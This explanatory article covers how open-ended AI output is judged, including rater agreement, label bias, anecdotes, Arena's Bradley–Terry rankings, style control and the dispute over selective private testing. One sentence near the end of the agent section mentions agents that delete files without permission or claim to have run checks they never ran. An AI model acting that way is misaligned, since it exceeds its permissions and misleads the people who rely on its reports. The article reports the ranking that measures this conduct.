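# Judging the quality of open-ended AI output, and how far anecdotes about AI progress can be trusted

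## What does it mean to measure quality when there is no right answer?

People often ask AI models for work that has no single correct answer, such as stories, essays, advice, speeches and page designs. Researchers call this open-ended output. It is awkward to evaluate because a program can't mark it against an answer key, as it can with a mathematics benchmark, so a person or another model has to judge it. Researchers collect these judgments as votes, panel scores and ratings by other models. Ordinary users form their own by working with a product for a while, then tell other people about their experience. Companies and the public use all of these judgments to decide which model is better and how fast AI is improving, so it matters how the judgments are made.

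Suppose a user asks two models for a short condolence letter to a colleague, Maria, whose father died last week. The user mentions having met him once, at Maria's wedding. Letter A has five plain sentences, including a memory of her father dancing at the wedding and an offer to take over her Thursday meeting. Letter B has three paragraphs, with an image of grief as a tide and an assurance that her father is at peace.

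A marker with an answer key checks whether the given answer matches the right one. The letter to Maria has no single right version, and marking A and B by their resemblance to one good letter would penalise any good letter that took a different approach. Stories raise the same difficulty. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of paired stories from Reddit for testing automatic judges, starts from the observation that open-ended narratives "lack ground truths".

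### Four things people call quality

Part of the trouble is that "quality" covers at least four different things.

One part of quality is correctness. The user never mentioned dancing, so the warmest detail in letter A is invented, and Maria may well remember that her father spent the evening in a chair. Anyone who has the prompt can spot the invention. A second part is craft, which includes whether the sentences flow and whether the tide is a fresh image or a worn one. A third is fit to the reader's purpose. If the user and Maria barely know each other, three paragraphs on grief would be embarrassing, and if her family is not religious, "at peace" may grate. A stranger comparing the two letters can't know any of this. The last part is preference, or what a particular reader happens to like. Someone who has just lost a parent may love the tide image and be unable to explain why.

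Letter A could easily be better on fit and worse on correctness, and a vote for "the better letter" combines all four of these qualities without showing how much weight the voter gave each. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) asked 51 mostly technical volunteers which criteria they use to judge a model's output, and 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their own workflow. They also point out that two people can apply the same criteria but weigh them differently, and so prefer different responses even when both are correct.

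One way to find out how much of "quality" is really correctness is to compare texts that are equally correct. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed research group and the M-A-P collective, did this with 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, screened for bad grammar, factual slips and large differences in length. The remaining differences were in originality, style and emotional pull. The paper tested reward models, which AI developers train to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Reward models score up to 95% on an established test full of safety violations, factual errors and ignored instructions. On the matched pairs, those that only output a score averaged 52.7%, when guessing would get 50%. Most of what these models had learned about good writing was apparently how to spot mistakes. Some reward models that write out their reasoning first did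 much better, up to 81.8% on the English pairs, so the pairs did contain detectable differences in craft. The dataset includes only pairs where at least two of three trained annotators agreed on the winner, so it tests craft on which trained readers mostly agree and leaves out purely private taste.

### Where the judgments come from

Nearly all the evidence comes from four sources. Public votes come from preference arenas, sites where visitors compare two anonymous responses and a statistical method such as the Bradley–Terry model turns the results into a ranking. A vote costs the organiser very little and represents whoever chose to visit. Expert panels must be paid and trained (the 11 annotators for *Beyond Correctness* each had eight hours of training), and they represent the standards of a few people in one field. A model judge is a language model that scores or compares responses. It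 needs only computing time, and it indirectly represents the people whose judgments went into its training. A personal impression, often formed through vibe-testing (informal trials with one's own prompts), takes the user some time and represents that user.

Researchers can also pay ordinary readers instead of waiting for volunteers. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) paid each person £1 to rate five pieces of relationship advice, a task of about nine minutes.

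### Relative, absolute and blind judgments

A judge's verdict can be relative (letter A is better than letter B) or absolute (letter A is good enough to send). Relative verdicts are useful when two letters are close in quality, because readers can often notice a difference too small to show up on a five-point scale. But one letter will be judged better even if both are dreadful, and if the form doesn't allow ties, readers with no preference still have to pick one.

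Absolute verdicts need a scale whose scores have defined meanings. In *Beyond Correctness*, 0 means fundamentally flawed, 1 means formulaic, 2 means competent, and 3 means creative and fit to publish. Subtracting one score from another gives a relative verdict, which is how the paper made its pairs. Relative verdicts can't be converted back into absolute ones, because a model could win nine comparisons in ten and still write letters that aren't good enough to send.

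Absolute scores depend partly on how strict the judge is. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, differences between raters accounted for about 29% of the variation in quality scores, and differences between texts for only about 19%. A generous rater and a severe one may rank the texts in the same order but score each one a full point apart. Some researchers therefore collect both absolute scores and relative preferences. For *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three annotators scored 100 responses from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Annotators separately gave relative preferences on another 30 pairs, with the order shuffled and the models' names hidden.

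In a blind judgment, the judge doesn't know which person or model wrote the text. This matters because knowing can change the judgment. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4, by now an old model, write its own version of each. They asked 556 people which version better matched the intended style. Without labels, people chose the AI's version 55.3% of the time. That fell to 47.8% with correct labels and rose to 61.5% when the labels were swapped. The texts were identical throughout, so the labels alone moved the result by almost 14 points. When thirteen AI models did the same task, the labels moved their choices by 34 points.

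Labels don't always affect ratings that much. Festor and colleagues used advice for a friend facing a breakup, a task similar to the letter to Maria, with half the advice written by people and half by GPT-4. In their first experiment, the label made no reliable difference to quality ratings, but nearly a third of the participants failed a check on whether they remembered their instructions, so many had probably not absorbed the label. The second experiment showed the label and an icon on every page. Advice labelled as human then averaged 3.91 out of 5, against 3.60 for advice labelled as AI. The actual source made a bigger difference, with GPT-4's advice averaging 4.05 and the human advice 3.46. An unblinded test can therefore still rank the writing correctly, but nobody can tell beforehand whether the label will shift the result slightly or reverse it. Blinding can also fail, because a reader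 who knows a model's habits may recognise its style.

### Consistent judges and valid ones

A judge of writing can be consistent but wrong, like a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning. A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict again on the same material, or if several versions of it agree. It is valid if its verdicts track what someone wants to measure.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three other institutions, shows how much a model judge and human readers can disagree. The researchers made 60 pairs of short stories, with one story in each pair written by a model trained to reason before answering and the other by a model without that training. A judge that combined five model set-ups favoured the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, and each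 set-up on its own leaned heavily the same way. Seven human readers, judging the same stories blind, gave the reasoning models 55% of their votes. The researchers had some reason to trust the model judge, because it had earlier tracked human ratings fairly well on an older and more uneven set of stories (a correlation of 0.64). But its near-unanimity on the new stories wasn't evidence that it was still measuring what readers cared about.

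But a judge's validity always depends on which of the four meanings of quality it is meant to measure. A judge that reliably catches invented memories in condolence letters is valid for correctness, but it may be useless for predicting which letter Maria would rather receive.

The simplest way to compare two judges is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which they choose the same response. The number looks higher than it deserves to, because two people tossing coins would agree on half the pairs. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

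κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If two judges each choose the first response half the time, p_e is 0.50. Fein and colleagues measured 73% agreement between the best ready-made model judge they tried and the preferences of Reddit readers. Assuming p_e is 0.50, kappa for that judge is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46, a little under half of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. If agreement were 60%, kappa would be only 0.20.

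A percentage of agreement is hard to interpret on its own because chance agreement rises when judges both favor the same model. If both choose model A's response 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of pairs by chance (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2), and the same 73% agreement then gives a kappa of about 0.16.

For three or more judges, researchers use relatives of kappa, such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which also put chance at 0 and full agreement at 1. The results for fiction vary widely. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three annotators compared stories from a specially trained model with stories from the small model it was based on. Any two of them agreed on 77% to 85% of pairs, for a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55. The seven readers in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* agreed on 54%, for an alpha of 0.07, barely better than chance. Agreement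 depends on the material as much as on the judges, so the low alpha doesn't mean those seven were bad readers. They were unanimous on three of the 60 pairs, where one story was clearly better, and in most of the others the stories were probably too close in quality for the readers to agree.

### Mistakes and tastes

Low agreement doesn't show why the judges disagreed. One may have been tired, misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button. Or each may have read both letters carefully and wanted different things from them.

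*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes two statistical models. In the first, each item has a single true value, and every judgment equals that value plus error, which may arise because the item is hard, the judge has a standing bias, or the judge is having a bad day. In the second, each judge has their own true value for the item, made up of a part that all judges share and a stable personal departure from it. Judgments still contain error, but it is error in expressing the judge's own view.

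The choice between them decides whether averaging makes sense. If ten people guess the weight of a parcel, their random errors tend to cancel out, and the average beats most of the individual guesses. But if half of a group of readers find "at peace" consoling and give letter B a 5, while the other half find it presumptuous and give it a 1, the average is 3. A bland letter that every reader rated 3 would get the same average. Adding more readers would make the average more precise, but it still wouldn't reflect any reader's opinion. The useful result is the split, along with some idea of who is on each side.

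Researchers can help separate mistakes from differences in taste by asking annotators to review their own work later. Chew and colleagues used a dataset in which four annotators labelled 500 items, explained their labels, and two months later reviewed the explanations without knowing who had written them. They were judging whether one sentence follows from another, which sounds far more clear-cut than judging a story. On ambiguous items, the odds that an annotator's label differed from the consensus were about nine times higher, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own labels were, if anything, lower. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the ambiguity measure was based on the pattern of labels. Still, annotators who disagreed with the majority and stood by their labels two months later seem unlikely to have simply made mistakes.

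The seven story readers showed a similar pattern. For six of them, the overall choice lined up well with at least one specific quality, such as engagement or authenticity, but the mix of qualities varied by reader. Random clicking would not produce that pattern. Seven students are too few to establish types of reader, but their differences suggest that the majority of another seven might have voted the other way.

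Researchers used to treat all disagreement between raters as noise and average it away. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces the change in thinking, from Aroyo and Welty's argument that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the material to Plank's term for it, "human label variation". For chatbot responses, the newer view seems closer to the truth. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that more than 30% of the examples in two public preference datasets contain disagreement, and that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined samples of such disagreements and found that people differed over length, formatting, the background and goals a response assumed, whether a refusal was appropriate, and taste. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) cites substantial disagreement even among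 specialists rating the novelty of research ideas.

### What an anecdote is worth

Much of what people believe about AI models comes from anecdotes rather than organised judging. For example, a user posts the letter that a new model wrote to Maria and says it made them cry. This is a real observation, but the user chose to share it, and there is no record of the cases that nobody shared. The user may have generated one letter or twenty, and other users may have got flat letters and seen no reason to post them.

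Medicine has long used this kind of evidence in case reports, which are doctors' accounts of single patients. *Chiropractic and children* explains that a patient may well have improved with a treatment, but no one can estimate how common the improvement is unless someone also describes the similar patients who failed to recover. *The value of case reports* adds that selection and reporting tend to over-represent positive or unusual cases. *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, a critique of a method for identifying learning disabilities, objects to isolated success stories from people who have a stake in the method and don't explain how they picked the cases. The same objection applies to a company that shows off its new model's best story without mentioning how many stories the model generated.

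Anecdotes are still useful. A single letter with an invented dance in it proves that the model can invent a memory and gives researchers something to test, but it doesn't show how often the model does this. Anecdotes also turn out to be right fairly often. When G. R. Venning followed up 47 anecdotal reports of drug side effects in 1982, 35 proved clearly correct, but it took the follow-up to tell them from the other 12.

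## How do preference arenas turn votes into a ranking?

A preference arena can collect millions of blind votes instead of relying on individual anecdotes. People widely cite the leaderboard of the largest one, Arena, as a measure of AI quality. Arena uses a fairly simple statistical model to turn its votes into scores.

### One vote

Suppose the user who needs a condolence letter for Maria types the request into Arena. The site sends it to two models that it chooses and shows the answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The user can continue the conversation with both, then votes for the better answer, declares a tie or chooses "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes this procedure and analyses the early votes it produced.

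Visitors can also pick two models by name and compare them, but only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena also screens for answers that leak a model's identity and removes votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

Arena calls each comparison a battle, and public models usually have about the same chance of appearing in one. Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least one of the two models to be publicly available. The other may be an unreleased model under a codename. Its developer sees the results privately and can withdraw the model, so companies have some control over which results become public. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it.

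Since May 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, counting the vote only if the user picks a winner. Arena found that users in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat. It now estimates both biases and removes them from the scores.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, within a research group called LMSYS. It later became a company, LMArena, and shortened its name to Arena in early 2026. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the method, reported 240,000 votes. By November 22, 2026, the site's text ranking alone listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

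### From votes to scores

The simplest ranking would list each model's share of wins, but a model that happened to face weak opponents would look too good. The Bradley–Terry model solves this by giving every model a strength and predicting each result from the difference between two strengths. On Arena's scale, if model A has score a and model B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(a − b)/400))

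Equal scores give 50%. A 100-point lead gives 64%, and a 400-point lead gives about 91%.

Arenas choose the scores that make the votes people cast most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. With only two models, if A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, the best-fitting probability that A wins is 60%, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 points.

Scores are harder to fit with a third model. Suppose B also wins 60 of 100 battles against C. Two leads of about 70 points would put A about 141 points above C, so A should beat C 69% of the time. If A wins only 60 of 100 battles against C, no set of three scores can reproduce all three results. The fitted scores put A about 47 points above B and B about 47 above C, which predicts that A beats B 57% of the time, B beats C 57% and A beats C 63%. These scores don't match any single result exactly, but they do reproduce each model's total number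 of wins. Arena solves the same problem for 427 models at once. It also weights the battles so that a model doesn't gain or lose from appearing more often than others.

Arena used to calculate its scores with Elo, the rating system from chess, and many people still call them Elo scores. Elo adjusts two players' ratings after each game, and someone has to choose how large the adjustments are. The University of Michigan (2025) notes that the rankings can depend on such settings. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so it needs no such setting and the order of the votes doesn't matter.

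The basic formula covers only wins and losses. A common convention counts a tie as half a win for each side. A "both are bad" vote judges the answers against a standard rather than against each other, and the formula can't record that because it uses only the difference between two scores. If voters rejected both letters to Maria, that would reveal something important about the models, but lowering both scores equally would leave the difference unchanged.

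### What the gaps mean

The scores at the top of the ranking are very close. The table shows five models from the text ranking in early September 2026, as reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena results from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The last column applies the formula above.

| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Predicted win rate for Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ± 5 | 27,189 | – |
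| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1505 ± 4 | 72,099 | 50.3% |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1504 ± 11 | 2,906 | 50.4% |
| 12 | Kimi K3 (Max) | 1489 ± 5 | 18,090 | 52.6% |
| 22 | Qwen3.8-Max | 1480 ± 6 | 13,346 | 53.9% |

Someone who switched from the 12th-place model to the first-place one could expect to prefer the new model's answer about 53 times in 100, if their tastes and prompts matched those of the average voter. Few people would notice that difference in daily use. The lead was similarly small in late November, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points and the model in 15th place had 1,493. That gap predicts a 55% win rate for the leader.

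The numbers after the ± signs are 95% confidence intervals, which reflect the role of chance in which votes came in. One way to estimate this uncertainty is the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the existing votes, refits the scores to each and measures how much they vary. LMArena has replaced this with a much faster formula that estimates each score's variance directly. In the example output of *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, OpenAI's o3 has a variance of 11.09. The square root is 3.33, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of ±6.5 points.

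More votes make the margin smaller, but slowly. When two models are evenly matched, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a margin of roughly 680 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. For the 27,189 votes on Claude Fable 5, that gives ±4, close to the published ±5. A model from the Chinese company Baidu had 179 votes in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), a December ranking that used only 52,096 votes. The formula gives ±51 for that model, and the published margin was ±47. It was in first place, but its true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 38th.

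Arena publishes that range as the "rank spread". A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. In the September ranking, Claude Fable 5's interval ran from 1502 to 1512. Five other models in the top ten had intervals reaching above 1502, so its worst possible rank was sixth or lower. Kimi K3, in 12th place, could have been as high as fifth. The calculation is cautious because the worst case puts one model at the bottom of its interval and all its rivals at the top of theirs.

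A difference can be statistically clear and still be small. The intervals for Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 don't overlap, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But voters preferred Fable 5 only slightly more often.

### Scores depend on the other models

A score of 1,500 has no meaning by itself. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would leave the predictions unchanged, so the publisher has to choose a zero point. The *Arena-Rank* example uses a different zero point from the website's, and o3 is in the example's top ten with a score of only 1,079.

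A model's rank can also change when the model itself hasn't. Claude Fable 5 fell from first place in September to sixth in late November because stronger models had joined the list, though its score only went from 1507 to 1504. The average opponent also improves over time. Chen and colleagues estimate that a model drawn from the battles of August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023, a gap of about 220 points. A model that won half its battles in 2023 would therefore have won far fewer a year later, even with the same answers.

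New models' scores can move for less obvious reasons. In early August 2026, IT之家 reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max had entered the text ranking in fifth place, with 1496 ± 10 points from 3,327 votes. A month later it was 22nd, with 1480 ± 6. The first score may have been high by chance, or the later voters may have brought different prompts, but the published scores don't show which.

Comparisons between distant models are indirect. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was still on the list in November 2026, in 307th place, but hardly anyone can have compared it side by side with Gemini 4 Carbon. The fit connects them through a chain of other models, each compared with some of the others. This works if a model A that beats model B by a certain margin also beats the models B beats. Singh, Nan and colleagues argue that this assumption fails when users' prompts change over time and Arena retires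 models early. Two models may then have earned their scores on quite different tasks. If too few battles link one group of models to another, the ranking between the groups becomes unreliable.

An arena score is relative, so it can't show whether a model is good enough for a particular job. The share of "both are bad" votes looks more useful for that, but voters' standards for choosing that option have shifted.

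### Style control

Letter B to Maria has three paragraphs, while letter A has five sentences. If voters tend to like longer answers, B's model gets some of its votes just for length. Arena's researchers faced a similar puzzle in 2024, when GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, which LMSYS (2024) published that August, added style to the Bradley–Terry model. Their method, style control, measures four things about each answer: its length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each one it calculates the difference between the two answers relative to their total. For length,

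z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes sense because 20 extra words matter more in a short answer. For answers of 500 and 520 words, the divided difference is −0.02, and for answers of 20 and 40 words it is −0.33. (Arena counts tokens, the word fragments that models process, rather than words.) The fit then estimates the models' strengths together with how much each style difference affects the votes. It can separate the two because the same model gives the longer answer in some battles and the shorter one in others.

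In an invented example, letter A has 80 tokens and letter B has 240, so z is −0.5, and a difference of 1 is worth 100 points in the fit. Letter B then has a 50-point advantage from length, and its model should win 57% of such battles even if the two models are equally strong. If it does win 57%, style control gives it no credit for the extra wins. A style-controlled score estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

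In the 2024 ranking, the correction moved two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first. Length had by far the largest effect of the four.

But an answer may be longer because it contains something useful, such as a worked explanation in a reasoning problem, an example Li and colleagues give. Style control can then remove credit that the model deserved. They call the analysis observational and propose randomised trials to separate the effects of style and substance. The value of style also varies by task. When Arena launched a ranking for models that search the web in August 2025, it found that style affected votes differently there and went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model while it investigated.

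### Rankings for particular kinds of work

Arenas calculate a category ranking the same way, but use only the votes in that category. For creative writing, Arena (2026) had 1,508,322 votes by November 22. Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 1,525 points, but eighth in the overall text ranking. Gemini 4 Carbon, the overall leader, was fourth in creative writing.

The differences can be large enough to change which model someone should choose. Meta's Muse Wonder was ten points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 overall but 37 points behind in creative writing, which predicts that Fable 5.2 would win 55% of their creative writing battles. On prompts about software and IT, Arena (2026) ranked Muse Wonder third and Fable 5.2 outside the top 15. A user who wants help with the letter to Maria should look at the creative writing ranking, though that category also includes many kinds of writing that have little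 in common with a condolence letter.

Arena introduced an expert ranking in November 2025, together with eight occupational categories such as law and medicine. "Expert" refers to the prompts, which are the 5.5% that Arena picks out as the most specific and needing the deepest reasoning. The voters are still whoever wrote those prompts.

In the web design ranking, people ask for a website or an application and vote on the results. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that models do well when the result looks appealing and works as the user intended. Scores are further apart here than in ordinary chat. In early September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the web ranking with 1797 points and the tenth model had 1625, a gap that predicts Astra would beat it 73% of the time. The top ten models in the text ranking were 15 points apart. Perhaps the web gap is larger because people can spot a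 broken button or an ugly layout more easily than a slightly weaker paragraph. In February 2026, Arena split the web ranking into simple pages and larger applications with several files.

### Agents

Pairwise votes suit short answers, but an AI agent may spend an hour on a task, using a command line, searching the web and writing files. Few users would read two full versions of that work to choose a winner. So in June 2026 Arena launched a separate ranking for agents, based on evidence from ordinary working sessions.

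Arena (2026) started with five signals. Two recorded whether users marked a task as a success and whether their messages contained more praise than complaints. A third recorded whether the agent successfully carried out corrections. The other two measured how long an agent took to recover from a failed command and whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist.

Each session gets a randomly chosen model, as in a clinical trial, so a difference in average results between two models should come from the models themselves and not from one of them attracting harder tasks. Arena first reported the results as "net improvement" over a baseline that mixes all the models equally. In August 2026, the leader on Arena's agent ranking (2026) was Claude Opus 5, at +12.19%. Arena has since moved to an index with scores in points.

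Choosing signals that reward the right behaviour is difficult. The original score for corrections covered only what happened after a user pointed out a mistake, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. In September, Arena changed the score to count every turn it could judge. In October, it fixed a similar problem in the score for failed commands, and it now uses a language model to decide which failures were the agent's fault. Both changes moved scores even though the agents stayed the same.

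Claude Fable 5.2 ranked eighth for chat but was well ahead of the other models at extended coding work. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covered 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models by November 22, it led by 107 points. The win-rate formula doesn't apply to this index because it isn't built from pairwise votes. In October, Arena (2026) introduced another ranking that compares how often agents do things such as delete files without permission or claim to have run checks they never ran. A user who saw only the final answer might well have voted for some of those sessions.

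### What one overall ranking takes for granted

The overall ranking averages voters' tastes, so it can hide a split between them. Suppose 60% of voters always prefer plain letters and 40% always prefer ornate ones. A model that writes plainly will win 60% of its battles against an ornate one and end up 70 points ahead. It would get the same score if every voter chose it 60% of the time. The ranking would then be decent advice for everybody, but when voters are split, it is wrong for 40% of them every time.

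The result also depends on who votes. If the proportions were reversed, the ornate model would be 70 points ahead, although neither model had changed. Arena's weighting corrects for how often each model appears, but not for how its voters differ from any wider population. Chiang and colleagues found that Arena voters agreed well with expert raters, which is some evidence that the voters judge carefully, but doesn't show that they share the tastes of, say, people writing to a grieving colleague.

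The mix of prompts matters just as much. Software and IT made up about a third of the votes in the text ranking in November 2026, and creative writing about a sixth. These proportions follow what visitors typed, not a decision about how much each subject should count. A different mix could reorder the top of the list, where scores are only a few points apart.

Other organisers try to correct for who votes. *HUMAINE*, a leaderboard described on Hugging Face, also uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model, but it weights its raters to match a chosen target population. It also reports several dimensions of quality instead of a single ranking. Weighting requires information about each rater, which a website open to anyone mostly doesn't have, and someone still has to decide whose preferences to represent.

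## How far can an arena ranking be trusted?

An arena ranking can mislead people even when every vote is honest and the Bradley–Terry calculation is correct. Companies may choose which of their results become public, and two models may be so close that a handful of votes decides their order. Voters may also reward an answer's style more than its content. People use the scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025) in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*.

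The criticism he was writing about came mainly from researchers at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) assembled records of about 2 million battles and audited 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories. They began the work after one of Cohere's models seemed to be getting fewer battles than its rivals. They have an interest in the outcome, and so does LMArena, as Arena was then called. LMArena answered them almost point by point.

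### Private tests

Arena's public records leave out tests of unreleased models, so Singh and colleagues had to find the models themselves. From January to March 2025, their script opened 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models who they were and who had trained them. Such battles don't count towards the ranking. The researchers counted 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. A smaller search of the ranking Arena keeps for models that can read images found 16 more from Meta.

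The counts are approximate because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Several models whose answers named OpenAI or Google were LMArena's own experiments. The search also covered the weeks before Meta released its Llama 4 models, when Meta had more to test than usual.

Singh and colleagues called this private testing an unstated policy. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the policy had been public since March 2024. The old policy page (LMSYS, 2024) mostly supports LMArena, because it already allowed anonymous tests and withdrawals. But it describes testing one model and doesn't mention entering many versions and releasing the best, so readers couldn't tell from it how extensive private testing might be. LMArena didn't add a sentence allowing multiple variants until it revised its *Chatbot Arena Policy* in 2025.

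Whether large companies got special treatment is harder to settle. LMArena said that anyone could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that in 2025 it had tested nine for Cohere, two to three times as many as it had tested for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues reply that Cohere had never tested privately before their study, and that they learned only in November 2024, when they questioned the organisers, that other companies were testing several variants. They found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena's offer was not much use to developers who hadn't heard of it, but the records don't show which developers knew about it.

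### How choosing the best result inflates a score

Suppose a company enters ten copies of the same model under ten codenames. Each copy gets its own voters and prompts, so the scores differ by chance. Suppose the standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is 10 points, which is roughly what a model has after 1,200 votes (Arena's minimum is 1,000). The company then publishes the highest of the ten scores.

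Any single copy is as likely to score too low as too high. But the highest score can be less than x points too high only if all ten are. If F(x) is the chance of this for one copy, the chance for all ten is F(x)¹⁰. To find the midpoint, set that equal to one half:

F(x)¹⁰ = 0.5, so F(x) = 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.933

On a bell curve, 93.3% of results fall below a point 1.5 standard errors above the centre. So half the time, the best of the ten copies will score at least 15 points too high. The average error is almost the same. For N copies it is

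average error = SE × ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

where SE is the standard error, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the share of the curve below z. For ten copies the integral is 1.54, which gives an average of 15.4 points. The table shows the average for other numbers of copies.

| Identical copies tested | Average error with 1,200 votes each | Average error with 3,000 votes each |
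|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 14.3 |

Singh and colleagues use a shortcut, SE × √(2 ln N), which is accurate only for very large N. For ten copies it gives 21 points instead of 15.

A 15-point advantage means winning 52% of battles against an equally good model, which no user would notice. But it could make a big difference to a model's rank, because only 15 points separated the top ten models in Arena's text ranking in September 2026.

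The error shrinks as new votes arrive, because the later voters had no part in choosing the winner. If a score combines 1,200 votes from the private test with 10,800 from after release, an error of 15 points falls to 1.5. LMArena made this point in its reply, and Singh and colleagues accept it for identical copies. The later votes help less with publicity, since companies announce their scores at launch.

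The two sides are close on the size of this effect. For 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, LMArena's simulation found an error of about 11 points, Singh and colleagues give 17.7, and the exact calculation gives 14.3. The dispute was mainly over a chart in which Singh and colleagues simulated gains of about 100 points from private testing. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, objects that this result depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen themselves. That objection is right, so the 100-point figure is not evidence about Arena.

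### Real variants are not copies

A company's variants usually differ in their training data or settings, so some really are better than others. Choosing the highest scorer therefore selects for quality as well as luck.

In one example, Singh and colleagues assume that the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, each score has a standard error of 6.3 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points, and the best of the 50 should score about 47 points above the average variant. Luck accounts for 6.3² / 21², or 9%, of the variance and the same share of the winner's lead. About 4 of the 47 points are therefore luck, which new votes would remove, and the other 43 are a real advantage with Arena's voters.

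This supports LMArena's argument that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a developer find its best model. But a developer that enters only one model doesn't get the same chance to find a winner. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues show that a company whose models are weaker on average can overtake a stronger rival by entering several. The 43 points measure only how much more Arena's voters like that variant, which could be because of better reasoning or a chattier tone.

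Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves, entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap, so the scores give no reason to think that the copies differ. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in four. But the reply doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that publishes only the higher score is exploiting such chance differences.

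The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring one. Both versions had been finalists in Cohere's internal tests, and the company could reasonably have released either.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Choosing the best variant is easier to defend if the company then releases it. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, which Willison quotes in *llama 4*, mentioned "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put Meta second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first reported that Maverick itself was in second place, then corrected his post when he noticed that the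 score was for the experimental version.

The model on the leaderboard was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta hadn't released. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers said that Meta hadn't interpreted their policy as they expected, and that it should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The downloadable version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AiNews.

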